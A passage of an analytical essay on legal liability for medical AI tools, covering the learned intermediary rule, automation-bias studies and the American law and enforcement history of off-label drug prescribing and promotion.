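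In 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, and lost the use of his legs. The vaccine caused polio in fewer than one person per million, but health officials had projected only about 0.9 natural cases per million adults for 1962, so the choice of whether to take it was close. Nobody weighed those risks for Davis individually. The town had no doctor, and the pharmacist who gave out the vaccine had not read the leaflet packed with each 100-dose bottle. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (Merrill, 1968), a federal appeals court held that warning the local medical society was not enough, and that Wyeth had to warn the people taking the vaccine or oblige the society to do it. One of Wyeth's salesmen had helped to organise the clinics, so the company knew that the public was hearing only reassurance.

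The exception for contraceptives exists because the doctor plays a smaller part in the decision. Carole MacDonald had a stroke at about 29, after three years on the pill. A jury found that the manufacturer had adequately warned her gynaecologist but not her, because its booklet for patients described blood clots in the brain without using the word "stroke". Abrams (1985), writing for the highest court in Massachusetts, upheld the verdict in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*. She reasoned that healthy women largely choose the pill for themselves and may see the doctor about it only once a year. The dissenting judge listed more than a dozen decisions that followed the ordinary rule and just one that departed from it.

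New Jersey's highest court added an exception for products advertised directly to patients. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, to women on television and in magazines, allegedly without mentioning that removing it could be painful and leave scars. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, O'Hern (1999) wrote that an industry spending $1.3 billion a year on consumer advertising could hardly claim it had no way to reach patients. Few courts have followed New Jersey. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm that defends drug companies, found no other court that had adopted the exception, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to do so in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). A developer that advertises a prescription AI tool to patients would therefore keep the rule's protection in most states.

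### Whether a clinician can assess an opaque model

Many writers on medical AI doubt that clinicians understand these systems well enough for the learned intermediary rule to make sense. *Beyond Automation* calls the rule a useful analogy, but a strained one when a clinician cannot realistically reconstruct or verify what the system did.

A clinician can responsibly use a model without understanding how it works if the developer supplies error rates for patients like the one being treated. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and they could do so responsibly because they knew roughly how often it helped and harmed, and in whom. If the developer has not measured a model's error rates, the clinician has no way to work them out.

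Opacity matters more when the clinician has to decide whether a particular output is wrong. A doctor who knows that a drug can damage the kidneys can check the patient's kidney function before prescribing it, but a low sepsis score gives the doctor no comparable fact to check. Generative systems can also support a wrong answer with fluent, invented evidence. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that under realistic working conditions the developer is better placed than the clinician to detect this kind of failure, which is the reverse of what the rule assumes. That seems right for a busy ward, though a clinician who has ten minutes and library access can check whether a cited study exists.

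### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Its contribution to harm can be written as

share of cases with an accepted error = P(system is wrong) × P(clinician accepts the output, given that it is wrong).

Better engineering can reduce how often an AI system makes errors, but the learned intermediary rule depends on the expert catching the errors that remain. Experts could miss a larger share of those errors as the system improves and they stop checking it.

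*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
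|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so the gap may exaggerate how much the wrong ones hurt performance. The researchers also made the system wrong far more often than a commercial product should be. Even so, the most experienced readers missed more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

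Training doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases. About 70% chose to consult GPT-4o. Physicians randomly assigned to receive suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. GPT-4o is now an old model, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends less on its abilities than on how the physicians treated it.

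*AI Consilium (2026)* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations, an obvious remedy, did not remove the effect.

Two recent studies in pathology found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* had experts estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29 assessments, correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong judgement. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave in to a wrong suggestion.

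The other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)*, allows a better estimate of that. In a randomised crossover trial, pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 of those, or 0.2% of all assessments, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting its error, though improvements outnumbered losses overall.

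The results differ partly because the tasks differ. A pathologist can often see from the slide that a diagnosis is wrong, but a clinician rating how suspicious a mammogram looks is easier to sway. A court should therefore want evidence about the particular tool and task before it treats a clinician's review as an effective safeguard. None of these experiments tested a tool that fails by not raising an alert, as the sepsis tool did.

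### Three arrangements

How well the rule fits depends on what the human does. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes AI that works behind a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. In a third arrangement, the AI effectively makes the decision and a person signs it off.

| Assumption | AI advises a clinician | AI advises a patient | AI acts with nominal sign-off |
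|---|---|---|---|
| The expert understands the risk | If the developer has measured and disclosed it | No expert | Perhaps in general |
| The expert judges independently | In part, depending on the task | No expert | Hardly |
| The expert knows the patient | Usually | No expert | Often only from the record |
| The expert controls access | Not if the tool runs on everyone | No | On paper |

Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect developers whose tools reach patients through a clinician, such as software that flags drug interactions. The sepsis tool is a harder case because a hospital committee switched it on for the whole unit, without any doctor prescribing it for the child. The committee, which could understand the developer's statistics, had never met the child, and the nurse who knew the child probably did not know the statistics. In *Davis* the medical society likewise decided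 for everyone, and the court would not let the manufacturer rely on that decision.

But the remedy in *Davis* doesn't suit this case. Davis could have refused the vaccine, whereas the parents of a sick six-year-old can do little with a warning about software sensitivity. The nurse could respond to one by checking the child more often. Section 6(d) covers "other health-care providers" as well as prescribers, so a court could keep the rule and still hold that the developer had to warn the nurse.

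When a chatbot advises a patient directly, no clinician stands between them, so the reason for the rule no longer applies. Etkin and Joralemon give the example of a chatbot that reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, which together can cause dangerously low blood pressure. They also cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. A notice telling users to consult a doctor does not make the doctor an intermediary, because a doctor who never hears about the advice cannot correct it.

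Etkin and Joralemon see a more immediate consequence for doctors, who may have to start asking patients whether a chatbot has advised them. Doctors must already ask what their patients are taking, but the answer can leave out a drug that a patient stopped taking on a chatbot's advice. In a survey they cite of nearly 1,700 American physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. A lawsuit over a failure to ask would be hard to win today, because courts judge doctors mainly by what competent colleagues do, and few doctors seem to ask routinely. It would become easier if the question became a normal part of taking a medical history.

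Nominal sign-off is the arrangement most open to abuse. Suppose software drafts decisions on repeat prescriptions and a doctor approves 400 of them in two hours, or one every 18 seconds. The developer describes the doctor as the decision-maker in its contract, but its own logs record how long each approval takes. It therefore has reason to know that the doctor is not in a position to reduce the risk, which is the condition in section 6(d) for warning patients directly. Utah has gone further with a pilot that lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions, which is at least more candid than nominal sign-off. Etkin and Joralemon set the pilot aside because it raises separate questions about who may practise medicine.

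### The same idea outside medicine

Suppliers of industrial goods have related defences. One of these, the sophisticated user defence, applies when the injured person belongs to a trade whose members already know the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician sued after breathing toxic gas from heated refrigerant. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim because trained technicians know or should know about the gas, whether or not he did.

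The bulk supplier rule covers a company that delivers a product in bulk, such as a tanker of solvent, to a factory. The company has no package to label and cannot easily speak to the factory's workers, so it may rely on the factory to warn them if that reliance is reasonable. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's highest court applied a similar test to a supplier of raw asbestos. The supplier must warn the buyer, or know that the buyer is aware or should be aware of the specific danger, and must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn others. The asbestos supplier had not shown this conclusively, even though its customer was an experienced asbestos manufacturer.

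The component supplier rule, in section 5 of the Third Restatement, covers parts that another company builds into its own product. The supplier is liable if the part was itself defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Suppose a firm sells pharmacies an app that suggests doses. The app is built on a larger company's general-purpose model, which often gets children's doses wrong, and a child is injured.

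If the model's developer had told the firm about this weakness, the developer could usually rely on the firm to add safeguards or warn the pharmacies. That reliance would be less reasonable if the developer knew the firm was two programmers with no pharmacist. If the developer knew about the weakness and didn't disclose it, the firm's general expertise would be a poor defence, because the firm could not learn of an undisclosed test result through its skill with software.

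If nobody had tested the model on children's doses, the firm would probably bear most of the responsibility. A part is not defective merely because it doesn't suit one buyer's special purpose, and the firm chose that purpose. This also answers much of the worry that the Character Technologies ruling raised about licensing out models, because Google allegedly helped integrate its model into the app, which is the kind of involvement section 5 requires.

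Unlike a steel company, which cannot change the beams in a finished bridge, the developer of a hosted AI model can replace the model overnight, even after a customer has tested it and built it into a product. The customer's tests then describe a model that the product no longer uses. A developer that wants to rely on its customers' expertise should at least tell them about such changes and give them time to test again.

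### When a clinician accepts bad advice

Many people think clinicians should answer for the advice they accept. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* describes the view of Abràmoff and colleagues, who would hold clinicians liable for assistive AI whose output they can evaluate independently, and creators liable for autonomous AI that a provider used properly and within its label. This division is appealing because clinicians know the patient, make the final decision and carry insurance, and they have a reason to look for mistakes if they expect to answer for them.

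*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls it a legal fiction that AI systems only ever advise. Clinicians are unlikely to catch most of a system's errors, particularly when their employer has told them it performs better than they do. On this view, clinicians bear responsibility for faults they cannot see.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Abràmoff and colleagues hold clinicians liable only where independent evaluation is possible. The automation-bias studies show that clinicians could often make such an evaluation but do not do so reliably. A fair test would be whether a competent clinician, with the time and information available, would have noticed the error. The nurse might fail that test if the child was plainly very ill, but probably not if the early signs were subtle.

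Negligence law already applies roughly this test, so a clinician who misses an invisible fault should not be liable, though an insurer may still settle to avoid a lawsuit. The greater danger is that nobody is liable. The nurse can say that a competent nurse would have missed the fault too, and the developer can say that it warned the hospital and left the judgement to professionals. If both are right, the child bears the loss unless the hospital was careless. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, expects courts to deny fair compensation in this way if they rely too heavily on regulators' review and physicians' expertise. Courts could avoid much of the problem by refusing to apply the learned intermediary rule to risks that the intermediary could not realistically have caught.

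### When a clinician rejects good advice

Suppose a doctor on the adult ward, where the sepsis tool works well, dismisses a correct alert and the patient dies. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that as such tools become part of the standard of care, physicians may have to rely on them or risk a malpractice claim.

Overriding good advice is a real problem. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people tend to reject algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using it did not clearly outperform AI alone.

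Despite such averages, a doctor who overrides a tool usually meets the standard of care as long as many competent doctors still treat the tool as optional. Courts occasionally require more than a profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court found two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. A court could one day rule similarly against doctors who don't use an accurate, inexpensive AI check.

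The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because negligence depends on whether the doctor's decision was reasonable when she made it. If she dismissed the alert because a recent operation explained the fever, and recorded that reason, she has a good defence even if she was wrong. She would not have a good defence if she had switched off all alerts because they were annoying.

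## How off-label prescribing divides responsibility, and how it has worked

Off-label use means using an approved drug or device for a purpose, patient group or dose that its approval does not cover. A doctor may lawfully give a child a drug approved only for adults, for example, which is much like what the hospital did with the sepsis tool. Since 1962, when Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs work before selling them, American law has broadly allowed doctors to prescribe off-label but barred drug companies from encouraging it.

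### The parts of the American arrangement

The FDA approves a drug for specific uses, and the company must show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective for each one. The drug's label, a document written mainly for doctors, lists the approved uses, the doses and the known risks. The FDA requires separate proof for each use because evidence for one use "provides no guarantee of the effectiveness or safety of additional uses", as it wrote in *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025).

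The FDA does not generally regulate how doctors practise medicine, so they may prescribe a marketed drug for any condition they think it suits. Patients often differ from the people in the trials, and some have already tried every approved treatment for their disease. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the US Supreme Court called off-label use an "accepted and necessary" consequence of regulating medical products but not medical practice.

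A doctor who prescribes off-label is responsible for that decision under malpractice law, the branch of negligence law that covers professionals. Prescribing off-label is not negligent in itself, but courts differ on how much weight to give the label as evidence. Minnesota's highest court held in *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970) that departing from the manufacturer's recommendations can be enough to establish negligence unless the doctor explains it. Other courts treat the label as one piece of evidence among several. Doctors must tell patients about a treatment's important risks, but they usually don't have to say that the use is off-label. Pennsylvania's highest court took that view in *Southard v. Temple University Hospital* (2001), a case about bone screws in the spine.

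The manufacturer has to keep its label accurate as new risks emerge. If it doesn't, an injured patient may be able to sue it for failure to warn. Under the learned intermediary rule, however, a warning to the doctor is normally enough. Many courts extend the duty to warn to cover off-label uses that the company knows about or should expect.

Generic drugs are a large exception. Their makers must copy the brand-name label, so the Supreme Court ruled in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients cannot sue them under state law for failing to improve it. Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, and many off-label uses involve old drugs that are available as generics. A patient harmed by a generic can usually sue only the doctor, and bears the loss if the doctor's decision was reasonable.

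The FDA can also require a warning about a use it has never approved, under the drug-label regulation 21 CFR 201.57, if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and it carries a clinically significant risk. Antipsychotics are the best-known example. The FDA had approved them for illnesses such as schizophrenia, but doctors had long given them to agitated patients with dementia as well. In 2005 the agency reviewed 17 placebo-controlled trials in elderly patients with dementia. Over a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 2.6% of those on a placebo. The FDA put its strongest type of warning on the newer antipsychotics, and extended it to the older ones in 2008.

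Doctors remained free to prescribe the drugs to these patients. Dorsey and colleagues (2010) found that prescribing of the newer antipsychotics for dementia had been rising before the first warning and fell by 19% in the year after it. That is a substantial response to a label change, but most of the prescribing continued.

### How a manufacturer's conduct shows what it intends

A company breaks the law if it sells a product for an intended use that the FDA has not approved. The FDA and the courts infer the intended use from what the company writes, says and does, including how it advertises and distributes the product, so the company's own declaration of intent does not settle the matter.

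Drug companies asked the FDA to consider only their promotional claims when deciding what use they intend for a product. The agency refused in a 2021 rule, under which it can still consider the product's design and how it is distributed, according to Citeline's *Off-Label Use Final Rule*. But the FDA will not conclude that a company intends an unapproved use solely because the company knows that doctors prescribe its product that way. Knowledge therefore matters less here than in the law on foreseeable misuse, where knowledge alone can create a duty to design against the danger.

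The prosecution of two executives at Acclarent, a maker of devices for ear, nose and throat surgery, shows what kind of conduct goes beyond knowing about off-label use. *United States of America v. William Facteau* (2023), a ruling by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, sets out the evidence. In 2006 the FDA cleared Acclarent's Stratus device as a spacer that would keep a sinus open after surgery and moisten it with salt water. But the company had designed Stratus to release the steroid Kenalog over about two weeks, and had sized the pores in the device's small balloon for that thick liquid, so salt water ran straight out.

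Acclarent had planned to get clearance for the spacer first and for the steroid later. The FDA rejected a change to the instructions in 2007 and told the company to apply for a new clearance. Acclarent then had to halt two clinical studies, the first because the FDA judged it a significant risk to patients and the second after reports of adverse events. It never completed a study that could support the new use, but it began selling Stratus in 2008.

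Acclarent's sales staff learned to describe its Stratus device as a way to deliver the steroid Kenalog. The FDA does not hold it against a company when it answers doctors' unsolicited questions, so Acclarent trained its staff to ask leading questions that would prompt surgeons to bring up Kenalog. At a large medical conference, staff on the American side of its booth sent surgeons who asked about uses to the international side, where colleagues told them about the steroid. In training sessions, surgeons practised filling the device's balloon with Kenalog or with coffee creamer, which looks similar. Stratus brought in $33.5 million between 2008 and 2011.

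In 2016, a jury convicted William Facteau, the chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, the head of sales, of ten misdemeanours each. These offences do not require proof of bad intent, and the jury found that neither man had meant to defraud or mislead anyone. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

### Whether the government can punish truthful claims

Both men argued that prosecutors had violated their First Amendment right to free speech by using truthful statements against them. The objection is serious. If doctors may lawfully use a product in a certain way, and professors and journalists may recommend that use, it is not obvious why only the manufacturer should be barred from recommending it.

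The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted a version of this argument in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for two symptoms of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. The label warned that nobody had established the drug's safety in patients under 16. In 2005 Caronia told a doctor that it could also help with insomnia and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The doctor was working with investigators and recorded him. A jury convicted Caronia of a misdemeanour, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 100 hours of community service.

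Two of the three appeal judges overturned the conviction. The government said it had used Caronia's words only as evidence of what the company intended the drug for. But prosecutors had highlighted his promotion of the drug more than forty times in their closing arguments without once describing it as evidence of intent, so the majority concluded that the government had prosecuted him for the speech itself.

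The majority then applied the Supreme Court's test for commercial speech, which lets the government restrict a truthful statement about a lawful activity only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no broader than necessary. Drug safety was plainly a substantial interest. But doctors could prescribe Xyrem off-label whatever Caronia said, so the majority doubted that restricting manufacturers' speech did much to protect patients. It also thought the government had narrower options, such as requiring disclaimers or limiting off-label prescriptions of particularly dangerous drugs.

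Three years later, a federal trial court in Manhattan (S.D.N.Y.) went further. Amarin sold Vascepa, a drug made from fish oil, for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It wanted to tell doctors about a trial in people whose levels were merely high. In *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015), the court declared that Amarin could make truthful and non-misleading statements about that use, and that the government could not prosecute it for misbranding based on those statements.

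Facteau and Fabian relied on both decisions, but the First Circuit upheld their convictions. It applied *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that allows prosecutors to use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. The case against the two men also rested on the size of the pores, the training and the company's internal plans. The trial judge had told the jurors they could not convict based solely on truthful statements about an unapproved use, though they could consider such statements along with the other evidence.

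The two appeals court rulings can be reconciled, but the distinction between them is narrow. A company that has only described a sound study to doctors has a good defence, at least in New York, while one that designed its product for the unapproved use and trained surgeons in it does not. Most companies would fall somewhere in between. Tyler, in *U.S. v. Facteau*, an article for the Food and Drug Law Institute, notes that the verdict followed "a string of losses dating back over fifteen years". Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025) observes that the FDA's latest defence of its speech rules relies heavily on *Facteau*. Ropes & Gray had filed a brief in that case for several large drug companies.

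The best argument for restricting even truthful off-label promotion is that the restriction gives companies a reason to run larger studies. A small study can be accurately reported and still be wrong about whether a drug works. If a company could expand its market by publicising such a study, it would have little reason to pay for a larger one that might fail. After *Caronia*, Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, called the prospect of promotion without well-controlled trials "a nightmare", according to Pink Sheet's *Off-label Ruling’s Potential Fallout Is “Terrifying,” FDA’s Temple Says*.

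The later history of the two drugs supports neither side completely. In 2010 the FDA declined to approve Xyrem's active ingredient for fibromyalgia, a use Caronia had recommended. The FDA did approve a wider use of Vascepa in 2019, after a trial of 8,179 people taking statins in which 17.2% of those on Vascepa had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 22.0% of those on a placebo. Critics suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the benefit. Amarin had started the trial in 2011, well before it won the right to promote the use, so the ruling neither led to the trial nor stopped it.

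### The 2025 guidance and enforcement in 2026

The FDA's January 2025 guidance is meant to let companies give doctors useful information about unapproved uses without allowing ordinary advertising. A company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbook chapters about an unapproved use, along with its own explanation of them. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must disclose what doctors need to know to judge the studies' weaknesses. If the company follows these recommendations, the FDA will not treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use. The policy does not cover promotional methods such as celebrity endorsements and gifts.

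The FDA's guidance on communications about unapproved uses of medical products is final but has not taken effect. In March 2026 the FDA still marked it "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office had not approved the information the guidance asks companies to provide. The agency must publish a notice before putting it into practice, according to McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products*.

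The FDA has continued enforcement in the meantime. On March 13, 2026, it sent a warning letter to ImmunityBio, the maker of the cancer drug Anktiva. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) reports that the agency called a television advertisement and a podcast misleading, and treated both as evidence that the company intended the drug for uses outside its approval. In the following quarter, the FDA's drug promotion office posted ten milder "untitled" letters and no warning letters, by Covington's count. Those figures cover all drug promotion, so they are weak evidence about off-label promotion in particular. The constitutional dispute also continues. Vanda Pharmaceuticals has brought another challenge, which Steptoe's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* describes from the viewpoint of the firm that defended Facteau.

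### How much prescribing is off-label

The most frequently cited estimate of off-label prescribing comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), who used a 2001 survey in which office-based American doctors recorded which drugs they prescribed and for what. Across 160 common drugs, about 21% of prescriptions were off-label. The researchers checked each use against a standard drug reference and found that 73% of the off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support. These poorly supported prescriptions made up about 15% of all prescriptions for the 160 drugs.

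A treatment that lacks supporting evidence may still work, because often nobody has tested it. The figures also don't show the large differences between drugs. For example, more than 80% of prescriptions for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, were off-label.

Later studies measured different things, so they cannot show whether off-label prescribing has grown. *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* (Vijay, Becker and Ross, 2018) examined a national sample of 1,548 visits by adults to psychiatric practices in 2012 and 2013. In 12.9% of the visits, the patient received at least one drug for a psychiatric condition it was not approved to treat. The researchers used a deliberately conservative method and excluded patients with more than one diagnosis, who may be the most likely to receive unusual prescriptions.

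Some off-label uses are close to the approved one. The FDA has approved escitalopram for generalised anxiety, for example, but not citalopram, which contains the same active molecule. Other off-label uses rely on a side effect. Amitriptyline is approved for depression, but some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease that makes swallowing difficult, take it because it dries the mouth. Frost, Okun and colleagues (2011), in *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, analysed reports from members of PatientsLikeMe, a website where people with long-term illnesses record their treatments. Only 104 of 1,197 reports on amitriptyline (9%) listed depression as the reason for taking it. Among members with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who took the drug, 40% took it to dry the mouth.

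Members of a website reported that amitriptyline had a moderate or major effect in 52% of their off-label ratings, compared with 40% of their ratings for depression. This is weak evidence that the drug works better off-label, because the members were not a random sample, there was no comparison group and some of them would have improved anyway. Several of the researchers also worked for the website.

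Off-label prescribing is especially common for children, whom companies have historically left out of trials. Hoon and colleagues (2019) estimated that American doctors ordered at least one off-label drug at 18.5% of children's office visits between 2006 and 2015. Rates are usually higher in hospitals. *Off-Label Medication* (Rusz, Ősz and colleagues, 2021) cites a Spanish unit for newborns where 44% of the medication was off-label, and several studies in which about half of all cancer treatment was off-label. Limiting doctors to approved uses would leave many of these patients without drug treatment.

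### Whether patients come to more harm

Eguale and colleagues (2016) carried out the most informative study of safety, following 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The clinics' electronic records required doctors to enter the reason for each prescription, which most records leave out. Doctors also recorded when an adverse event led them to stop a drug or change the dose. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and about four-fifths of those lacked strong scientific evidence.

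| Type of use | Adverse events compared with on-label use, after adjustment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All off-label | 44% higher | 30% to 60% higher |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 54% higher | 37% to 72% higher |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 10% higher | 12% lower to 38% higher |

The absolute difference was small. Doctors recorded 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment off-label and 12.5 on-label, or about one extra recorded event for every 116 years of treatment. These figures would not include milder events that did not lead to a change of treatment.

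The study adjusted for factors such as age and other illnesses, but doctors may turn to off-label drugs for patients who are sicker in ways the records do not capture. It also measured only harm, so it cannot show whether the extra risk was worth taking. Even so, the pattern suggests that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether the use is on the label. The estimate in the last row of the table is uncertain, because its confidence interval is wide enough to include a fairly large increase in risk.

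Other research is mixed. Vijay and colleagues cite several studies that found more adverse reactions with off-label use, while Rusz and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of children's treatment that found no significant difference. For many children, off-label treatment means an established drug at a dose that paediatricians have used for years, which is different from trying an adult's drug for an unrelated disease.

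### What the fines achieved

The American government has acted against off-label promotion mainly through two kinds of case. In criminal cases, prosecutors charge a company with misbranding, usually because its label lacks adequate directions for the use it was promoting. In civil cases, the government argues that the promotion led to false claims for payment by causing doctors to prescribe drugs that public health insurance does not cover. Employees who report the promotion can receive a share of what the government recovers, and many of the largest cases began with an employee's report.

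Neurontin, the brand name of gabapentin, was an early example. The FDA approved it in 1993 as an additional treatment for epilepsy. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine and other conditions. According to the Justice Department, the company promoted it for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better. Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty in 2004 and agreed to pay more than $430 million. Neurontin's sales had reached about $2.7 billion in 2003.

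Five years later, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, and one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to a felony. The case mainly concerned Bextra, a painkiller that Pfizer had promoted for uses and doses the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion over several drugs. It pleaded guilty to promoting the antidepressants Paxil, for patients under 18, and Wellbutrin, for purposes such as weight loss. It also admitted failing to report safety data on a diabetes drug. The government alleged that the company had helped to publish an article claiming that Paxil worked in adolescents, although the trial had failed to show that it did. The FDA had warned in 2004 that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people.

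A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of paying the fine, F is its size and G is the profit from the promotion. If a company expects to earn $600 million from promoting an unapproved use and thinks it has a one in four chance of paying, the fine has to exceed $2.4 billion. The $2.3 billion settlement was less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales.

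Pfizer's history is the strongest evidence that the fines did not deter enough. The federal prosecutor in Massachusetts said that while Pfizer was negotiating the Neurontin settlement, other parts of the company were breaking the same laws. The rest of the industry did not stop either. The Second Circuit's opinion lists convictions or guilty pleas by GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Abbott and Allergan within two years of one another. The list is limited evidence, though, because some of the conduct predated the earlier settlements and nobody can count the promotions that companies decided against. Large settlements have become rarer since about 2013, which could reflect deterrence but could also reflect prosecutors' caution after *Caronia*.

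Private lawsuits added to the cost. Kaiser, a health insurer and hospital operator, sued Pfizer to recover what it had spent on Neurontin prescriptions induced by the promotion, and a federal appeals court upheld an award of $142 million in 2013. Pfizer had to pay even though thousands of independent doctors had written the prescriptions. Their decisions did not break the chain of causation, because the whole purpose of the campaign was to influence them.

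### How evidence from children reaches the label

Fines discourage companies from promoting an untested use, but they do not make companies test it. Frost and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may have no incentive to study a use that doctors have already adopted, since a trial is expensive and a bad result could reduce sales.

American law deals with this problem most directly for children. Under a programme that Congress created in 1997 and continued in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002, the FDA can ask a company to study a drug in children. If the company completes the studies, it gets six more months of protection from generic competition. The extension also covers sales to adults. The company receives it even if the drug turns out not to work in children, which is sensible because a reward that depended on success would discourage companies from studying the uses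 that most need testing.

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 usually requires a company that seeks approval for a new drug, or for a new use or form of an old one, to study it in children too. The FDA can postpone the studies or waive them, for instance when the disease does not occur in children, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt. Under both laws, the results go into the label whether or not they are favourable. The FDA has recorded roughly 1,000 label changes of this kind.

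Some of the results have changed how doctors treat children. Studies of gabapentin found that children under five needed higher doses for their weight than older children, and that some children between three and twelve became hostile or aggressive. Doctors who scaled down the adult dose by weight would have given the youngest patients too little, and those who didn't know about the side effect might have mistaken it for bad behaviour.

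The reward can be much larger than the cost. Li and colleagues (2007) examined nine drugs and estimated that the six months brought companies a median net benefit of $134 million, ranging from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million. Patients and insurers pay for this through six more months of high prices. The incentive is strongest for drugs that sell well to adults, which are not necessarily the ones children need most, and it offers nothing for drugs that have already lost their patents. Public research money, which is much scarcer, has to fill that gap.

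### Supervised off-label use in France and China

European Union law neither forbids off-label prescribing nor regulates it in detail. In *Off-label drugs in laryngology*, Wierzbicka, Kopczyk and colleagues (2025) explain that member states decide how their doctors may use medicines. They add that a court is more likely to hold a doctor liable for an off-label prescription than for an approved one, but that professional guidelines and official approval of the use are a strong defence.

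France went further than most countries after a scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. The drug damaged heart valves, and experts have estimated that it killed between 500 and 2,000 people before its withdrawal in 2009. A 2011 law allowed the French medicines agency to issue a temporary recommendation for an off-label use that met a medical need. According to Rusz and colleagues, the agency weighed the evidence and the lack of alternatives, required the manufacturer to provide the information it had, and monitored patients under a protocol. A similar scheme for compassionate prescribing replaced these recommendations in 2021.

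Baclofen, a muscle relaxant that French doctors had begun giving to people with alcohol dependence, went through this process. The agency issued a temporary recommendation in 2014 that allowed high doses. In 2017 a study of insurance records linked high doses to more hospital admissions and deaths, and the agency cut the maximum from 300 milligrams a day to 80. In 2018 it approved the use at that lower limit. In the United States, no agency would have had to decide whether the use was acceptable unless the manufacturer applied for approval, and nobody would have had to collect the results.

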